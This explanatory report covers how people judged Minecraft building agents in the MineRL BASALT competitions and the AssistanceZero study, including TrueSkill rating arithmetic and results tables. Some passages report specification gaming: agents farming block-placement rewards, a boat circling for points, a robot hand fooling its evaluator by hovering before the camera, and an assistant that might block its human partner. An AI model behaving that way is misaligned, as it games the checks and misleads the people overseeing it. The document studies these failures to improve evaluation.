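# Human evaluation of assistant agents in Minecraft building tasks

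## Why does it take people to judge a Minecraft builder?

Minecraft is a video game set in a world of cubic blocks of materials such as earth, stone and wood. Players break blocks to collect them and place them elsewhere, and can build anything from a hut to a city. The game has no fixed aim, so players decide what to build, or whether to build at all. AI researchers use it to test agents, which are programs that take in the state of the game and choose one action after another, as a human player would.

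Most of the evidence on how people judge Minecraft agents as builders comes from two research projects. The organisers of the 2021 and 2022 MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) competitions showed people videos of agents at work and asked which agent had done better. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) had people build houses in the game alongside an AI assistant.

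People have to judge a Minecraft builder because the game's records don't show whether a house is a good one. Some other goals need no human judge. For example, the records do show whether the game's final monster, the Ender Dragon, is dead. Four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 model killed it after about 27 hours of play, dying 605 times along the way, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* explains that they worked from text, including the positions of blocks and creatures, and never from pictures.

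### The village house

BASALT has four tasks. In three of them the agent finds a cave, makes and photographs a waterfall, or pens a pair of farm animals. The fourth, BuildVillageHouse, is the one that is mostly about building. The player starts in a village, a cluster of houses and farms that the game generates along with its inhabitants, in a style that varies with the surrounding landscape (plains, savannah, taiga or desert). The task text in the documentation of MineRL, the project that supplies the Minecraft software for the competition, has four requirements:

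- The new house has to be in the style of the village.
- It has to stand in an appropriate location, for instance next to the path through the village.
- The village has to come through undamaged.
- The player then has to give a short tour, turning slowly so that all the walls and the roof come into view, and end the session.

The player starts with 64 each of 28 materials, plus a stone axe and a stone pickaxe. The materials include oak, spruce, jungle and acacia wood, packed ice, cactus, cobweb and seven colours of dye, so choosing the right ones is part of the test. The limit is 14,400 steps, or twelve minutes at Minecraft's twenty steps a second.

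Human players who recorded demonstrations of the task got fuller instructions. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) includes these instructions, along with the recordings and the human judgements from 2022. The organisers told the players that they did not have to copy an existing house exactly, and that slight deviations within the same style were more interesting. Players could reshape the ground to make room and break blocks they had misplaced. Harming the village included taking animals out of their pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers.

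A person who has played a little Minecraft can follow all of this. Turning it into something a computer can score is much harder.

### Rules that a bad house can satisfy

Agents are usually trained with a reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does, and they learn to increase that score. For some Minecraft tasks the rule is easy to write. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto et al., 2023) describes a warm-up task from the 2022 competition in which the agent had to make a diamond shovel. The agent received a reward each time it obtained the next item needed for the shovel, and there was no ambiguity about whether it had the item.

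Counting blocks can identify some failed attempts at a village house, but it can't confirm that an agent built one. Human demonstrators clicked the right mouse button, which places blocks, around 180 times per house, so an agent that places none has surely failed. But if the reward is one point per block placed, an agent can collect points by piling dirt on a farm, or by repeatedly placing and breaking a single block until time runs out. If the reward is capped at 180 blocks, the agent can still earn all of it with a smaller pile of dirt. Milani and colleagues propose click counts as a rough sign of progress during training, but warn against making them the target because agents can easily exploit them.

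The place-and-break trick is an example of what researchers call specification gaming. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define this as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, an agent steering a boat in a racing game received reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It circled, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, and did not finish the race.

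A better rule might reward the agent when walls and a roof enclose a space. But a windowless dirt box would pass, as would a hole in a hillside with a block over the opening, or an existing village house whose doorway the agent has bricked up. If the rule also required a door, a dirt box with a door would still pass. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem with a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, and it flipped the brick over. (The reward was a fixed bonus once that face was more than three centimetres up, according to a reply under the LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming*.) A fuller rule would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the blue brick. Designers can easily miss such conditions, even though each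 is obvious once someone has thought of it.

The most promising way to score a house automatically is probably to compare it with a template. MineRL's documentation points to blueprints of the buildings in each type of village, so a program could check the agent's house against a blueprint, block by block, and reward the share that matches. In a hut five blocks square with walls three blocks high, the walls take up 48 positions, two of which are the doorway. An agent that fills in the doorway still matches 46 of the 48, or 96%, even though nobody can enter the house. A handsome house of a slightly different size could score badly, although the organisers preferred deviations to copies. A perfect copy would earn full marks even if it blocked the village path.

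Location and harm would need their own terms. Distance to the path is easy to measure, but a house can be close to the path and still block somebody's front door. A penalty for every changed block would penalise levelling the ground, which the instructions allow, and would miss an attack on a villager or an animal led out of its pen, since neither changes a block. An agent that stood still for twelve minutes would do no harm and score perfectly on this term. Someone would also have to combine the terms, and any fixed set of weights determines how much style can offset a given amount of damage. With the wrong weights, a stylish enough house would make up for a wrecked farm.

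In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) expected good reward functions for their tasks to be hard to write, and thought that any measure other than human judgement would probably need some formal specification. They call such tasks fuzzy, meaning that a person can describe them in words but nobody has written a formula for success. None of this proves that an adequate rule is impossible.

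Rohin Shah, the competition's lead organiser, explained in his newsletter why the agents could not be scored automatically. If a program could score them, a competitor could use the same program as a reward function, and the task would no longer be fuzzy. A reader objected that one could break the tasks into parts and score some parts automatically. Shah agreed that this was possible in Minecraft, but said the organisers had looked for tasks where it would not work. The organisers still allowed hand-written reward functions. In the discussion under the announcement post, *BASALT*, Shah explained that if such functions are hard to specify, people who are free to write them should still fail. He added that the organisers had dropped a couple of candidate tasks that looked too easy to solve this way.

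Part of the difficulty of scoring builds automatically came from a competition rule. Competitors could not take data from inside the Minecraft simulator, so even a check for closed walls had to work from the picture on the screen. An organiser with full access to the game's data could count blocks and test walls exactly. Shah conceded that the team could have designed tasks around that kind of scoring, but had not thought of any they liked as much. For the village house, the data would show whether there is a roof but not whether the house suits the village.

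### What a judge can see

People can often recognise a good outcome without being able to define it, and Krakovna and colleagues give this as a reason to learn from human feedback instead of writing ever longer rules. BASALT also relies on this ability when scoring agents. A human judge, who does not play, reads the task description, watches videos of two agents that started from the same spot in the same world, and picks the better one or calls a draw. A rating system called TrueSkill then turns many of these pairwise comparisons into a score for each agent.

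Judges compared houses in pairs rather than giving each a mark out of ten. Milani and colleagues explain this choice by pointing to agents that complete only part of a task. Four walls and no roof might be a three or a six, and different judges would use the scale differently. It is easier to say that four walls are better than a heap of planks. The form for the village house also asked whether either player had harmed the village, and which player had chosen the better location, built what seemed most like a house, used the right blocks, better matched the style and made the better-looking house. These are roughly the qualities that the candidate rules failed to capture, and judges assessed each of them by eye.

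Human judges have limits. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the competition, notes that judges watch a sharper version of the video that the agent itself receives. They therefore see only what was in front of the agent. If a cow escapes through a gap in a fence while the agent is facing a wall, the judge will probably not find out. The compulsory tour reduces this problem, at least for the outside of the house. Agents can game human judgement too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that fooled its human evaluator by hovering between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp.

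Judges may also overlook things that matter or give too much weight to things that don't. Shah and colleagues accept this but do not consider it a major problem for a competition, where entrants are trying to please these particular judges. They add that in real applications it would be important to check that the judges' verdicts correlate with real-world value.

### A good house and a helpful builder

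A BASALT agent works alone from a written task, with nobody to answer its questions, so a judge who watches the video sees nearly everything relevant to the verdict. Shah and colleagues hoped that later agents would work out what large project the people on a public Minecraft server were working on, and help with it. A good result isn't enough to show that such an agent helped, because the person might have built the same house faster alone.

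Laidlaw and colleagues study this situation as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at the start. In their version, the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG), the goal is the plan of a house. The person sees the plan as a transparent blueprint laid over the world, and the assistant does not see it. The reward function is a template match of the kind that fails for the village house. It counts how many blocks someone would still have to place or break to reach the plan, so a correct block earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. This rule works here without anyone judging the house, because the researchers have stipulated that the plan is exactly what the person wants.

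The study needs people because measuring an assistant's help means comparing what a person does with it to what the same person would have done without it. Two sessions could end in identical houses. In one, the assistant digs the foundation while its partner builds the walls. In the other, it keeps misplacing blocks, which its partner has to remove. A judge who saw only the houses could not tell the sessions apart. The full recording would show the judge these mistakes, but the judge would still have to guess how the person would have managed alone.

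Counting the assistant's own correct blocks is not enough to judge it. Laidlaw and colleagues tried training an assistant on only the reward from its own actions, and warned that this could be dangerous because such an assistant may have an incentive to stop the person from acting so that it can take the actions itself. They also did not think it practical to have people compare single actions, the way chatbot developers have people compare single replies. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movement, and it is unclear whether a step to the left is more useful than a step up.

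The researchers ran a live trial, in which a person plays alongside the assistant in the same world. They counted the blocks each participant placed and broke with an assistant, then divided that by the number the same participant needed alone. Participants also rated how helpful each assistant had been, said whether they agreed with statements about it (for instance, that it understood their intentions) and wrote comments. The block counts measure how much effort the assistant saved, and the ratings can reveal irritation or confusion that the counts don't show.

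Much of the training and testing used a program that plays the person's part, which Laidlaw and colleagues call a human model. Researchers can have it build a thousand houses and count the blocks placed and broken, as they would with a person. But it can't show what people think of the assistant, and its counts apply to people only to the extent that it behaves like them.

The live trial also leaves out most of what makes the village house task fuzzy. MBAG takes place in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with no village to match or neighbours to harm, and participants follow a plan that somebody else picked. They can report whether the assistant helped them carry out that plan, but not whether it could have chosen a sensible site or designed a house that anyone would want.

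## How did the BASALT competition turn human judgements into scores?

Each human judgement in BASALT compared two videos of the same task, but the organisers needed a single ranking of teams. They used TrueSkill to turn the judgements on each task into a rating for every agent, then combined each team's four ratings into a final score.

### One judgement from start to finish

In 2022 the judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online jobs for pay. A worker who accepted the job went to a page run by AIcrowd, where software picked one of the four tasks at random. The software then picked two agents and a world seed, the number from which Minecraft generates a world. Both agents had played in the world from that seed, so in the village house task, for example, they had faced the same village.

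The organisers had already recorded each agent in ten test worlds per task. Judges saw two of these recordings side by side, labelled left player and right player, under the task description. They could also open example videos of good attempts, with notes on why they were good.

The judge first ticked a box for each player that had harmed the village. Next, the judge answered seven comparative questions, each with the options left, right, draw and not applicable. They covered location, materials, style and looks, as well as which player was better at avoiding or clearing away unnecessary blocks and which seemed more like a human. The judge then chose left, right or draw for which player was better overall, and had to justify the choice in at least 100 characters, about one sentence. In an example that Milani and colleagues drew at random from the house task, the judge preferred the right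 player for managing to build a house, but complained that it had used the wrong type of block.

Only the judges' answers to the overall question went into the ratings. The specific questions were meant to help judges decide, and Shah and colleagues also wanted to use them to explain low scores to teams. A judge could therefore prefer the left player's site, style and materials but still choose the player on the right overall. Judges had no fixed weights for these qualities, so each balanced them differently.

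The organisers allowed fifteen minutes per judgement, but judges took a little over five minutes on average, and about six and a quarter for the village house. An agent could spend up to twelve minutes on its house, so watching both videos in full could take twelve minutes, even if the judge played them side by side at normal speed. Unless most agents stopped early, many judges probably skipped parts of the videos and could easily have missed a few seconds in which an agent trampled a farm.

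### From verdicts to ratings

*TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes a rating system that Microsoft built to match players of similar ability on its Xbox Live gaming service. BASALT treats the agents as players and a judge's verdict as the result of a game.

The older Elo system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, gives each player one number and moves points from the loser to the winner. TrueSkill keeps two numbers for each player: a mean μ, which estimates skill, and a standard deviation σ, which measures the uncertainty of that estimate. Milani and colleagues cite this measure of uncertainty as a reason for preferring TrueSkill to Elo. An agent's rating can change quickly at first, then changes more slowly as the uncertainty falls.

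The model treats an agent's true skill as a fixed but unknown number, and represents the current belief about it as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent's performance in each match is sampled from another normal distribution, centred on its true skill, with a standard deviation β that is the same for every agent. The agent with the higher performance wins if the gap is larger than a draw margin ε. Otherwise, the match is a draw.

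In a video game, TrueSkill's performance noise accounts for a player's good and bad days. The BASALT recordings were fixed, so the noise instead has to account for which of the ten worlds the software picked and which judge was watching. TrueSkill doesn't separate these two sources of variation, so it can't distinguish an agent that builds well in desert villages and badly in snowy ones from an agent that judges disagree about.

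After each verdict, the system applies Bayes' rule. Combinations of skills that made the verdict likely gain probability, and the others lose it. The resulting distribution is no longer exactly normal, so TrueSkill replaces it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, and this becomes the starting point for the next match. When there is no draw margin, the update after a win takes only a few lines:

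- c² = 2β² + σ² of the winner + σ² of the loser
- t = (mean of the winner − mean of the loser) / c
- v = φ(t) / Φ(t), and w = v × (v + t)
- the winner's mean rises by v × σ² / c, using the winner's σ, and the loser's mean falls by v × σ² / c, using the loser's σ
- each agent's variance σ² shrinks by the factor 1 − w × σ² / c²

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ is the share of the curve's area to the left of t. A more surprising result gives a larger v.

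On the scale that Herbrich and colleagues give for Xbox Live, two new agents each start with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3, or 8.33, and β is half the standard deviation, 4.17. Each agent's variance is then 69.4, β² is 17.4, and c² is 173.6, so c is about 13.18. The means are equal, so t is zero, v is 0.399 / 0.5 = 0.798, and w is 0.637. If a judge prefers the left agent, its mean rises by 0.798 × 69.4 / 13.18, or about 4.2, to 29.2, and the right agent's mean falls by the same amount to 20.8. Both variances shrink by about a quarter, so both standard deviations fall from 8.33 to about 7.2.

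A draw margin changes these numbers slightly. The documentation for TrueSkill, a Python package that implements the system, includes the same match with a margin that makes one match in ten a draw. The winner ends at 29.4 and the loser at 20.6. A win is slightly stronger evidence here because the winner had to be ahead by more than the margin.

If the same two agents met again (with no margin), the formula would give the first winner a 76% chance of winning. A second win would move each mean by only 1.8 points, to 31.0 for the winner and 19.0 for the loser. A win for the other agent would be less expected, so it would move each mean by 5.7 points, to 26.5 for that agent and 23.5 for the first winner.

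With one win each, the two agents should have equal ratings, but the agent that won most recently would be three points ahead. This happens because the update treats the two ratings as separate after every match and discards information from the match about how they are linked. The effect matters much less after thousands of verdicts, because each new one then moves the ratings only a little.

A draw also makes the ratings more certain. In the package's example, a draw between two new agents leaves both means at 25 but cuts both deviations to 6.46, which is more than a win does. The draw suggests that the agents are close in skill, but not which is better. The size of the cut depends on the draw margin, which should fit how often draws actually happen. With a margin suited to a draw rate of 80%, the same draw would cut the deviations only to about 6.7. Herbrich and colleagues set the margin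 from the observed share of draws, and the package's documentation recommends doing the same.

### Choosing which pair to show

There were too many possible comparisons to make them all. The 2022 evaluation covered 17 agents: the top 13 teams, a baseline the organisers trained by behaviour cloning (copying recorded human actions), an agent that acted at random, and two expert human players. These agents form 136 pairs per task. Showing every pair once in each of ten worlds for all four tasks would have taken 5,440 judgements, but the organisers obtained 3,049 usable ones.

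The organisers used the current ratings to choose the pair whose comparison would most reduce uncertainty about the ratings. Nearly everybody can predict the verdict between an expert human's village house and the output of an agent that presses buttons at random, so paying somebody to give it would hardly change the ratings. The organisers learn more from comparing two agents with similar ratings, because the verdict could go either way.

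Xbox Live pairs its players in a similar way, but to give them an enjoyable game. Microsoft describes a good opponent as one the player is likely to draw with. Herbrich and colleagues point out that the best matches for players are also the most informative, since the outcome of both should be hard to predict.

BASALT's method of choosing pairs favoured close matches, which produce more draws than random pairings. Its draw rates therefore probably overstate how often two randomly chosen agents would have looked equally good.

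### Combining four tasks into one score

The organisers computed separate TrueSkill ratings for each task because an agent that is good at finding caves may be bad at building. Adding up the four ratings would have given the most weight to the task with the widest spread of ratings.

Before the 2021 competition, Shah and colleagues published a plan to rescale the ratings on each task to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then average each agent's four results. A rating x becomes (x − μ) / σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on the task. They do not describe the uncertainty about any one agent.

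Rescaling the ratings on each task exaggerates small differences when all the agents perform similarly. Suppose three agents have ratings of 20, 25 and 30 on one task, and 24.9, 25.0 and 25.1 on another. Rescaling turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1. A difference of a tenth of a point, which could come from one judge's lapse of attention, then counts as much as a difference of five points.

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the final scores used a different formula, (x − μ) / max(σ, 1). It divides by the standard deviation of the ratings only when that is above 1, and otherwise divides by 1, so small differences stay small. The three nearly equal agents get −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The organisers used the same rule in 2022.

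The floor of 1 mattered a great deal in 2021, mainly because of the village house task. Final scores on that task ranged only from −0.12 to 0.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, while TrueSkill's uncertainty about a single agent was typically around 0.7. The judges had therefore found almost no difference between the houses. Without the floor, the formula would have multiplied these small differences by about eleven.

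Removing the floor would also have changed the winner. KAIROS won first prize after finishing far ahead on the waterfall task and slightly below average on the house task. Dividing each task's published scores by their own standard deviation, which undoes the floor, puts KAIROS fourth and the runner-up, obsidian, first. Even a floor of 0.5 would have left KAIROS third.

The house task clearly needed some protection against noise, which the floor provided. But the ratings for caves and animal pens also had standard deviations below 1 (about 0.55 and 0.75), and the floor probably shrank some real differences there. The organisers chose the value of 1 by judgement, and the order of the prizes depended on it.

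### Contractors in 2021, crowdworkers in 2022

The two competitions used different judges. In 2021 the organisers hired a small group of contractors, and the acknowledgements in their retrospective list eight people who provided the comparisons. The contractors compared agents until the ranking looked reasonably stable, which took thousands of comparisons. According to Milani and colleagues, 80% of the answers that year were draws.

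For 2022 the organisers moved to Mechanical Turk to get a larger pool of judges. To see the job, a worker needed at least 10,000 completed jobs on the site and an acceptance rate of 99% or more. The worker then had to pass an eight-question quiz on Minecraft, which asked things like what a bed does, which creatures can hurt a player and what a player can eat. Each question had several boxes to tick, and the pass mark was 65% of all boxes correctly ticked or left blank. This was a low bar, because most of the boxes were right answers and somebody who ticked them all would have come close to passing. The instructions also called for at least five hours' experience of the game, but the organisers could not check this.

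The written justifications served as a second filter. The organisers read them and threw out answers with duplicated or irrelevant text, along with those from workers who gave the same response every time. They discarded 417 answers, about 12% of the total, and kept 3,049 from 65 workers. They found the justifications helped substantially in spotting poor answers, and recommend them for future competitions. Justifications are less useful for catching a worker who skims the videos and writes a plausible sentence.

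About ten workers gave more than a hundred answers each, and the busiest supplied 10% of the total. Draws were much rarer than in 2021, though still common for the two tasks that involve a village:

| Task in 2022 | Valid answers | Draws | Share of draws | Answers naming a better agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 722 | 201 | 28% | 521 |
| Make a waterfall | 682 | 210 | 31% | 472 |
| Pen a pair of animals | 914 | 404 | 44% | 510 |
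| Build a village house | 731 | 320 | 44% | 411 |

The organisers collected extra answers for the animal pen and the house because judges had declared so many draws on those tasks. The extra answers offset the draws for the pen. The house still had the fewest answers that named a better agent, so the ranking of agents at house building is based on the least evidence.

There were fewer draws in 2022, possibly because some of the agents had become good. Teams that year could start from VPT, a model that OpenAI had trained on Minecraft videos and that could already move around the world, and the organisers did see better performance. But they also caution that the change of judges may explain the fall in draws. A contractor who works through hundreds of videos may start calling everything a draw, while a crowdworker who has to write a justification may look harder for a difference.

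The mix of agents had also changed, as the 2022 pool contained two expert humans and an agent that acted at random, none of which appear in the 2021 results. Judges are unlikely to call a draw between an expert and almost any of the programs, so adding the experts would have lowered the draw rate even if the judges and the submitted agents had stayed the same. To separate these explanations, the organisers would have needed both groups of judges to watch the same videos.

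### What the judging cost

Shah and colleagues estimated before the first competition that human evaluation would cost about $100 per submission. Teams made 271 submissions in 2021 and 504 in 2022, so judging them all would have been expensive. The organisers paid for judgements only after submissions had closed.

In 2022 the organizers spent $14,849 collecting the judgements, or about $4.90 for each valid answer and $870 for each of the 17 agents. They paid workers $3.75 per judgement, intending this to equal $15 an hour, but the workers were so much faster than expected that they earned about $44 an hour.

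Time was also a constraint. In 2021 the organisers finished the evaluation and named the winners only about a week before the workshop where they were to present the results, and advised future organisers to allow three months. Milani and colleagues report that the 2022 judgements were collected from November 2022 to January 2023.

The cost also left competitors with little reliable feedback while they were developing their agents. In 2021 the organisers ran a public leaderboard on which anybody could compare videos. Teams had to judge other teams' agents whenever they made a further submission, and a lottery with five prizes encouraged others to help. But Shah and colleagues report that the final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard's, and they blame a shortage of judgements. A team that used the leaderboard to decide which version of its agent to keep may have kept the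 wrong one.

The organisers replaced this system in 2022. Under the rules in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022*, an organiser watched a single recording for each task and graded it from 1 to 5, where 1 meant no better than random, 2 meant equal to the baseline and 5 meant human level. The leaderboard showed the average over the four tasks, and the grades did not affect the final result. This took little time and effort, but it brought back the absolute grades that pairwise comparison was supposed to avoid. A single recording can also show an agent in an unusually easy or difficult world.

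### Would another set of judges agree?

Shah and colleagues expected an exact repeat of the evaluation to produce similar results if there were enough comparisons. They did not expect identical numbers, since different people sometimes disagree about the same two videos.

The three prizewinning teams of 2021 had final scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the organisers accept that a second evaluation might put them in a different order. A rough calculation supports this. If TrueSkill's uncertainty is about 0.7 on each task and the errors on the four tasks are independent, the uncertainty of the average is about 0.35, far larger than the gaps of 0.06 between the prizewinners. The fourth team scored 0.05, half a point behind the third. The organisers call this a large difference, and it is much more certain than the order within the top three, though these figures don't put it beyond doubt.

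More judgements would reduce this kind of error, but they wouldn't correct a bias that the judges share. If most judges skip the part of the video in which an agent damages a farm, adding a thousand more judges like them will make the rating more precise, but it still won't properly account for the damage.

The scores also have meaning only within the group of agents that the judges compared. A score shows how far an agent is from the average of its own group. The winning scores of 0.67 in 2021 and 0.73 in 2022 therefore don't measure how much agents improved, especially since the 2022 group included two expert humans who raised the average. Nor do the scores measure how much of the task an agent completed. If every agent in a group failed to build a house, one would still come first, and an agent with a score of zero may have completed none of the task.

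To compare a new agent with those of 2022, a researcher needs people to judge it against the old recordings. Milani and colleagues published the recordings, judgements and software for this purpose, so nobody has to repeat the original 3,049 comparisons. However, the new judges would be different people, and any difference in how they judge would affect the new agent's rating.

The organisers collected no demographic data about the judges. Milani and colleagues explain that this protects the workers' anonymity, and acknowledge that it rules out studying how demographic factors influenced the verdicts. This matters less for factual questions, such as whether a pen has a gate, than for which of two houses is better-looking, where the answer may well depend on the judge's age, country or years of playing Minecraft. The data can't show whether the 65 workers had the same taste as other players.

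## What did the judges find in the BASALT constructions?

In 2021 the judges could hardly tell the teams' houses apart. In 2022 they rated the houses of one program, which followed a script written by its programmers, well above the rest but well below those of two expert players. The other two construction tasks, the waterfall and the animal pen, help explain both results.

### The 2021 winner and its waterfalls

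The highest house score in 2021, from a team called mina, was only 0.30 above the lowest, from the organisers' behaviour-cloning baseline. That gap is too small to rank the teams. Shah and colleagues had intended the house to be the hardest of the four tasks, and they concluded that teams had made little progress on it.

Scores on the other two construction tasks were more spread out. NotYourRL, which came third overall, scored highest on the animal pen with 1.59, followed by Obsidian with 1.00. No other team scored above 0.15. On the waterfall, KAIROS scored 2.81, while the next best team scored 0.21. KAIROS came first overall entirely because of its waterfall score, as its scores on the remaining tasks (−0.23 for caves, 0.15 for pens and −0.06 for houses) add up to slightly less than zero.

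Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) describe the KAIROS agent in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*. The team labelled 81,888 frames from human recordings and used them to train a classifier to recognise situations such as standing on a mountain top or facing an open area of about six by six blocks. A second program learned to walk around by copying human players. The team wrote the rest by hand, including a state machine, which is a fixed plan of which routine follows which. The state machine switched to the next routine based on the classifier's output.

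For the waterfall, the agent walks until the classifier recognises a mountain top. It piles up a few blocks for extra height, looks down and empties its water bucket. Then it walks forward, turns round and throws a snowball. In 2021, throwing the snowball ended the session and counted as taking the picture. The agent builds very little, because the game has already made the mountain and the water flows down it by itself.

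A house takes far more steps. The KAIROS agent looked for open ground and then replayed the actions of a person building a house in one of the recordings. It built its animal pens the same way. A replay doesn't correct misplaced blocks, as a person could. If the ground has a bump in it, or the agent is standing slightly out of position, the walls probably end up with gaps. The replay also can't adapt the house to the style of a different village.

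### Could judges recognise a good house?

The nearly equal house scores could mean that all the houses were about equally bad, or that people can't tell good houses from bad ones on video. The KAIROS team's own evaluation is fairly strong evidence against the second explanation. Goecks and colleagues collected 268 pairwise comparisons from seven people. The comparisons covered four kinds of player: the KAIROS agent, a version that explored at random instead of using the learned navigation, a behaviour-cloning agent, and human players from the competition's recordings. These are the TrueSkill ratings for which player did the task best, on a scale where everyone starts at 25:

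| Player | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 24.39 ± 1.62 | 33.89 ± 1.73 | 39.05 ± 2.53 |
| KAIROS agent | 26.53 ± 1.39 | 26.49 ± 1.48 | 23.81 ± 1.55 |
| KAIROS with random exploration | 23.16 ± 1.60 | 23.56 ± 1.38 | 25.81 ± 1.66 |
| Behaviour cloning | 15.16 ± 2.10 | 21.87 ± 1.94 | 19.83 ± 1.92 |

The human houses were rated 15 points above the KAIROS agent's, a gap about five times the combined uncertainty of the two ratings. So these judges easily recognised a proper house when a pair included one. The competition's judges in 2021 compared programs only with other programs, and probably saw few proper houses, if any.

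On waterfalls, the KAIROS agent was rated above the human players. The difference in ratings is only about as large as the combined uncertainty, but the judges preferred the agent in 70% of direct comparisons with humans. (That is probably seven or eight verdicts out of about eleven, since the 268 comparisons were spread over four tasks and six possible pairings.) The judges considered the agent faster in 90% of these comparisons and more human-like in 60%.

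This is weak evidence that the agent was better than people at making waterfalls. Goecks and colleagues point out that the human players were not always able or willing to do the task as described, and that they spent longer looking for a good spot. In 2022, two of the organisers, both expert players, recorded the human attempts and scored 2.42 and 1.94 on waterfalls, while the best program scored 1.21. Whether an agent beats humans at a BASALT task depends a lot on who recorded the human attempts.

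### GoUp's scripted house in 2022

The 2022 judges compared the programs with these two experts and with an agent that acted at random. The scores below come from Milani and colleagues' report on that year's competition, and the average includes the cave task:

| Agent | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human 2 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Expert human 1 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
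| GoUp (1st) | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Behaviour-cloning baseline | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Random agent | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

(The paper's text gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, but the four task scores average 0.73.)

GoUp was the only program that clearly stood out at building houses. Its score was about halfway between UniTeam's and the experts', and no other team scored above −0.14.

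The GoUp agent explored using a version of VPT that the team had fine-tuned on recordings of people looking for caves. As it walked, it used a classifier to detect flat ground, which the team had trained on 10,000 labelled images, half of them showing flat areas. When the classifier detected a candidate site, a script checked it by making the agent take a few actions and comparing the images before and after. If the ground was uneven, the agent dug or placed blocks to level it, and if that failed, it searched elsewhere.

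Once the agent had a site, it built the house with macros, which are fixed sequences of actions, with separate ones for pillars, walls and doors. It used the picture on the screen to work out which stage it had reached. It also used the Hough transform, a standard method for finding straight lines in an image, to stay squarely aligned. This alignment probably explains much of why GoUp did better than a plain replay of somebody's key presses, because small errors in direction add up over a long build and GoUp's agent could correct them along the way.

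The same approach worked much less well for the animal pen, where GoUp scored only 0.28. The team trained a detector on 4,000 images to find animals, but the agent still had to get two of the same kind into the pen and keep them there. Fixed sequences of actions are much less suited to this task than to building a wall, because animals wander while the agent is working.

UniTeam's agent copied human players instead of following a building script. It searched recordings of their play for a moment that resembled its current situation and repeated what the person did next. It used VPT to turn each situation into a list of numbers and picked the recorded situation whose list was closest to its own. It searched again once the two situations differed too much or 128 steps had passed.

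At twenty steps a second, 128 steps is 6.4 seconds. Human players took about six and a half minutes on average to build a house, so an agent working at their pace would have to build its house from at least sixty fragments, possibly taken from recordings of many different houses. A later paper by members of the team, *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023), found that VPT's lists of numbers mostly reflect how similar two scenes look. Two half-built houses can look alike from one angle and still need different blocks next. The method suits exploration better, and UniTeam's cave score of 0.56 was the highest of any program in 2022.

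For the lower-ranked agents, the house scores probably reflect little about how well they built houses. Milani and colleagues observed that all the 2022 agents could get around the world, and that they differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. If neither agent builds anything, a judge who doesn't want to call a draw has to compare them on something else. One judge of the waterfall task wrote that the preferred player hadn't finished, but "at least they seemed to know how to navigate and move around". Verdicts like this would put the baseline well above the random agent on the house task even if neither had built a wall.

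### A contest judged only on results

The judges saw only videos, so they could not tell whether an agent had learned to build or was following a script. The organisers allowed both. They wanted to encourage learning from human feedback, and Shah and colleagues had hoped that scoring agents on four different tasks would favour general methods over code written for a particular task. But in both years the winning team relied heavily on task-specific code.

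KAIROS changed its approach for the 2022 competition. It entered an agent that learned from demonstrations and from people's preferences between videos, which was much closer to what the organisers intended. It finished with an average of −0.36, slightly below the baseline. Milani and colleagues use the team as an example of the tension between a competition's aims and its scoring.

The organisers had tried to address this tension by offering separate research prizes. Five advisers each chose a team, and could look at the scores. Two chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt (which was trying to learn a reward function from human preferences), one chose KAIROS, and none chose GoUp.

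There is a good case for judging only the results. Shah and colleagues received very few questions about the rules in 2021, because any way of doing the task counted as progress. The related MineRL Diamond competitions restricted the methods that teams could use, so their organisers had to keep explaining the restrictions and checking that teams followed them. Also, someone who simply wants a house in a village doesn't care how the agent came to build it.

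GoUp's score is weak evidence of how well its agent would make any other building. The programmers would have to write new macros for a barn or a watchtower. UniTeam's method would only need recordings of people building barns, although its house score suggests that the barns would be poor. The judges' rankings are much better evidence of how the methods performed on these four tasks than of which method would do best on a new one.

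### What a success check leaves out

Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, reran several of the 2022 agents in that year's test worlds and compared them with newer ones. They counted successes instead of asking people to judge. GoUp built a house successfully in ten of eleven worlds (91%), and human players succeeded 100% of the time. Every agent that had learned its behaviour scored 0%, including the researchers' own agent, Mirror. Mirror generates a video of what should happen next, then works out the actions needed to follow it. All the agents were built or trained for Minecraft, and the comparison did not include general-purpose models such as Gemini 4.

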